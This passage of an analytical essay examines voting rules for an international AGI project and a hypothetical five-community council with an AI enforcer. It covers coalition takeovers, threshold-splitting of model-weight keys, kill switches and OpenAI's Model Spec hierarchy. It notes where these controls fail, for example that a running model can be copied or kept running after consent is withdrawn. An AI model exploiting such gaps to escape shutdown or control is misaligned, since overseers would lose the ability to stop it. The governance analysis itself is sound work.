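Any four of the other founders could block a major decision, including the four that supply chips, or Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Forethought hopes that the other founders will form a coalition before they negotiate with the United States. If all eight then voted as a bloc, the bloc and the United States would each have a veto and half of the voting power.

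### Why the United States gets a majority

Forethought gives the United States a majority mainly because it thinks the American government would not join otherwise. The United States leads in AI, and the most likely alternative to an international project is a US-dominated project anyway. A majority also allows quick decisions. The other founders accept the US majority because they would have even less say if the United States built AGI alone.

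Forethought has considerable doubts about the plan. It calls the note work in progress, expects many of the details to be wrong and does not intend to continue the research. Its worries include bureaucracy, bad decisions and more concentrated power than under well-regulated private development. It also says that such a small group of founders is unjust to most of the world's population.

The case for an American majority on ordinary decisions is plausible, but it does not justify letting the United States change the treaty alone. One of the plan's stated aims is that no single country should control superintelligence. The voting rules serve this aim almost entirely by requiring six founders to agree. The draft treaty omits this requirement, which is a serious gap.

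Even with that condition, the list of major decisions omits some that look important. Members may train a model that uses more than 10²⁷ computing operations only if the project approves and can check that the model won't be able to automate AI research. The list includes neither this approval nor a change in the limit, so the United States could apparently allow its own companies to train such a model and refuse permission to German companies.

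### What each coalition of communities could change

The table gives the smallest coalitions in the council of five that can pass a decision at each threshold, and the smallest that can block one.

| Votes needed | Can pass | Can block |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | AB, AC, ADE, BCD | AB, AC, AD, BCD, BCE |
| 67 | ABC, ABD, ABE, ACD | A, BC, BD, CDE |
| 85 | ABC | A, B, C |

Suppose again that instructions need 51 votes and amendments need 67. The drafters should check whether each coalition in the second row could also change the weights, the thresholds, the membership or the people who run the enforcer. Each of them could if the charter treats these changes as ordinary amendments.

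A could use this to take permanent control. With the votes of B and E, it could raise its own weight from 40 to 61, leaving the others with 60. If instructions need more than half of the votes, A could then issue any instruction alone. B and E might agree in return for money or protection, but A would need their agreement only once and would then have no need to keep its promises. An amendment that changes the weights is therefore much more dangerous than one that limits smoke, although both need 67 votes.

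The drafters could require 85 votes for any change to the weights or thresholds, so that only A, B and C together could make such a change. But this requirement is a clause in the charter. If 67 votes can amend that clause, A, B and D can delete it and then change the weights. To prevent this, the clause must also require 85 votes to amend the clause itself.

A threshold of 85 would still leave D and E exposed, because A, B and C could together take away all their votes. The headcount rule would help, since at least one of D and E would have to agree. But neither community would be completely safe unless the charter required a community's consent before reducing its votes, as the IMF's Articles require a member's consent before changing its quota.

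### From 51 votes to an amendment

A coalition with 51 votes may be able to gain amending power without any amendment. Suppose that the charter lets an ordinary majority suspend a community for breaking the rules, and that amendments need 67% of the votes of the members that remain. Each of the four smallest coalitions that can pass an instruction could then amend the charter after suspending a single opponent:

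| Coalition | Votes | Community it suspends | Its share of the remaining votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 65 | E | 68.4% |
| A and C | 60 | B | 80.0% |
| A, D and E | 55 | C | 68.8% |
| B, C and D | 55 | A | 91.7% |

A and B, for example, could suspend E over a minor breach, rewrite the rules and then let E back in. The last row should worry A most, because A may have joined only on the basis that no coalition could amend the charter without it. B, C and D could suspend A by simple majority and then change whatever they liked.

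The drafters could prevent this by fixing the amendment threshold at 67 votes, however many members are suspended. But that would make it easier to gain amending power by admitting new members. A and B have 65 votes, so they could reach 67 by admitting a friendly village with 2 votes. If the threshold were 67% of all votes, the village would need 7 votes. The safest solution is to require at least as many votes for admissions and suspensions as for amendments. Forethought's plan does this by listing refusing membership and removing good standing among the major decisions.

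If 51 votes are also enough to appoint the enforcer's operators, A and B could replace the current operators with people loyal to them. If B, C and D later won a vote, those operators might not carry out their instruction. Intelsat divided the power to appoint its director general between two bodies. The Board of Governors, where votes depended on use of the system, made the appointment, and the Assembly of Parties, where each country had one vote, had to confirm it.

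A coalition can change a rule if it can win every vote along at least one route to the change, so a rule's protection depends on its easiest route. A blockade like the one described earlier needs only an instruction with 51 votes, so raising the amendment threshold from 67 to 85 would not prevent it. Any power index calculated for amendments at 67 votes would also be wrong for the ban on aggression, because it would show A with a veto even though B, C and D could get the result they wanted without A.

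### Who decides what counts as an amendment

The obvious remedy is to treat any instruction that changes the effect of a rule as an amendment, but someone then has to decide which instructions do this. Intelsat's permanent treaty shows how easily this can go wrong. In the Assembly of Parties, matters of substance needed two-thirds of the members present and voting, and procedural matters needed a simple majority. A simple majority also settled disagreements about whether a matter was procedural or substantive, so in principle a bare majority could declare a matter of substance procedural and then pass it.

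On the Board of Governors, by contrast, the chairman decided whether a question was procedural. Overruling the chairman took two-thirds of the governors present and voting, with one vote each, so the decision stood if slightly more than a third supported it. A simple majority of governors could settle any question the chairman called procedural, and the American 40% carried no extra weight.

Under the opposite approach, any group able to block an amendment could insist on the higher threshold whenever it thought an instruction went too far. A could do this alone, and B and C, B and D, or C, D and E could do it together. Each group would have an incentive to do so whenever it was about to lose, so all instructions would in effect need 67 votes. For example, if D's militia crossed into C, A could block an instruction to rescue C by calling it an amendment.

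So the council cannot safely settle these disputes under either of its thresholds. If 51 votes decide, any coalition that can instruct the enforcer can also amend its rules, while if 34 votes are enough to object, a minority that can block amendments can block instructions too. The independent court suggested earlier seems better, as long as the coalition that wants the ruling cannot appoint its judges. The draft treaty for the AGI project does not specify who decides whether a matter is major. If that counts as an ordinary decision, the United States would make it.

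The council could also leave the question to the enforcer, which would refuse any instruction that broke the rules. This would be quick, and the enforcer would have no votes to gain. But its refusals would depend on its training, so whoever wrote its behavioural rules could decide what counted as an amendment.

### Rules that a company writes

The companies that build AI systems currently write these rules themselves. In October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgment for situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains its models to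 respect them. Developers can direct their own applications within those boundaries, and users can direct the model within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that anyone at the company can propose a change to the Spec, and that a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final version. OpenAI also collects public feedback, which it says has led to many changes. In voting theory, though, outsiders are null players because their feedback cannot settle the result.

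OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by authority, much as a charter ranks amendments above instructions, and the model should follow the higher-ranked instruction when two conflict. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the Spec remains the only source of root-level instructions, which neither developers nor users can override. The October revision moved the rule on controlling and communicating side effects from root level to a level that users can explicitly override. This may change little in practice, but it shows that OpenAI can weaken a rule's protection without a vote by the model's users.

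If the five communities built their enforcer on such a model, the council would probably have the standing of a developer, so its charter would rank below the Spec. This has some advantages, since a hard rule against helping to cause a catastrophe would bind A as firmly as E. But even a unanimous council could not override a root-level rule, while the company could change that rule by itself.

Under the revised Spec, models should also support oversight, correction and shutdown. A council would have to specify whose corrections the enforcer should accept. If it accepts them from the company that trained it as well as from the council, the company can change the enforcer's behaviour without any of the 67 votes otherwise required.

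OpenAI compares the Spec to a written constitution that needs something like case law to settle unforeseen cases. It also argues that published rules limit change, because any change has to be explicit. This would help E notice a new definition of aggression, but not prevent it. Publishing the rules doesn't guarantee that the model follows them. OpenAI says training can lag behind a new version of the Spec and can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with it. If A, B and D pass an amendment, someone still has to train the enforcer to follow it, and its behaviour may differ from what they voted for.

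Forethought's plan would put the company under contract to the member countries. Choosing the company and limiting the model spec are both major decisions. This would give the members a stronger position than a developer has now, provided that they can also control what the company does with the system.

### Votes, keys and switches

Carrying out a valid vote can depend on equipment that one member controls. In Intelsat's early years, the American government had a monopoly on the rockets that could put satellites into orbit, so the other members depended on it whatever the voting rules were. In an AGI project, the United States and the other members would depend on each other. The Netherlands might have about 2% of the votes, but it is home to ASML, whose chip-making machines nobody else can currently replace. The Dutch government could threaten to withhold them long before any vote.

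The opposite danger is that the United States could take over the data centres once AGI exists and ignore the treaty. Forethought suggests two safeguards. The project would encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founding members, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of those members agreed. It would also place half of its computing outside the United States and install kill switches that the leaders of all the founding members could access.

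Cryptographers have a standard way to divide a key into nine pieces so that any six are enough to recover it and five reveal nothing about it. The key is the value at zero of a polynomial of degree five, and each founder receives a different point on the curve. Six points determine the curve and therefore the key, but five are consistent with every possible key.

Under this physical rule, any six founders could unlock the model, even without the United States, although no vote can pass without it. Each founder has a ninth of the power over the key, by either index. As long as everyone respects the treaty, using the model takes both a valid vote and enough pieces of the key. The United States could win a simple majority vote to run the model and still lack the pieces to do so, while the other eight could have the pieces but no valid decision to use them.

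The pieces could also be allotted in proportion to votes. The council of five could reproduce its amendment rule by dividing a key into 20 pieces, giving 8 to A, 5 to B, 4 to C, 2 to D and 1 to E, and requiring 14 to use the key. A, B and E would have exactly enough, while A and B alone would be one short. A coalition that misused the lower threshold to pass an instruction then couldn't load a new version of the enforcer without the support that an amendment needs.

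The main weakness is that a model normally has to be decrypted before it can run. Whoever controls the machines may then be able to copy it or keep it running after the others withdraw their consent. Dividing the key therefore protects a stored model much better than a running one, and an enforcer would run all the time.

Kill switches are meant to shut down a running system, but their effect depends on how many founders must act. If each founder can shut down everything alone, New Zealand has as strong a veto over the project as the United States. If all nine must act together, the United States can prevent a shutdown, and the switches offer no protection against an American takeover. Letting any four founders act would match the number needed to block a major decision. The United States might accept only a milder version, in which each founder can disable its own share of the chips. If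 the other founders all did so, the United States would still have half of the computing. A switch on American soil is also useful only if the founders can use it before American soldiers reach it.

A switch lets its holder stop the system but not make it do anything. New Zealand, for example, could stop the system from being used against it. But stopping an enforcer can help an aggressor. If every community has its own switch and D's militia crosses into C, D can turn off the enforcer and continue its advance.

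The council could require any three of the five communities to agree before shutting down the enforcer, so that D would need two accomplices. But if the enforcer malfunctioned and closed only E's harbour, E would need two allies to stop it. It might be better to let each community suspend the enforcer's actions on its own territory for a few days, while still requiring three communities for a complete shutdown. E could then reopen its harbour at once, but D could not use its power of suspension to protect its militia in C.
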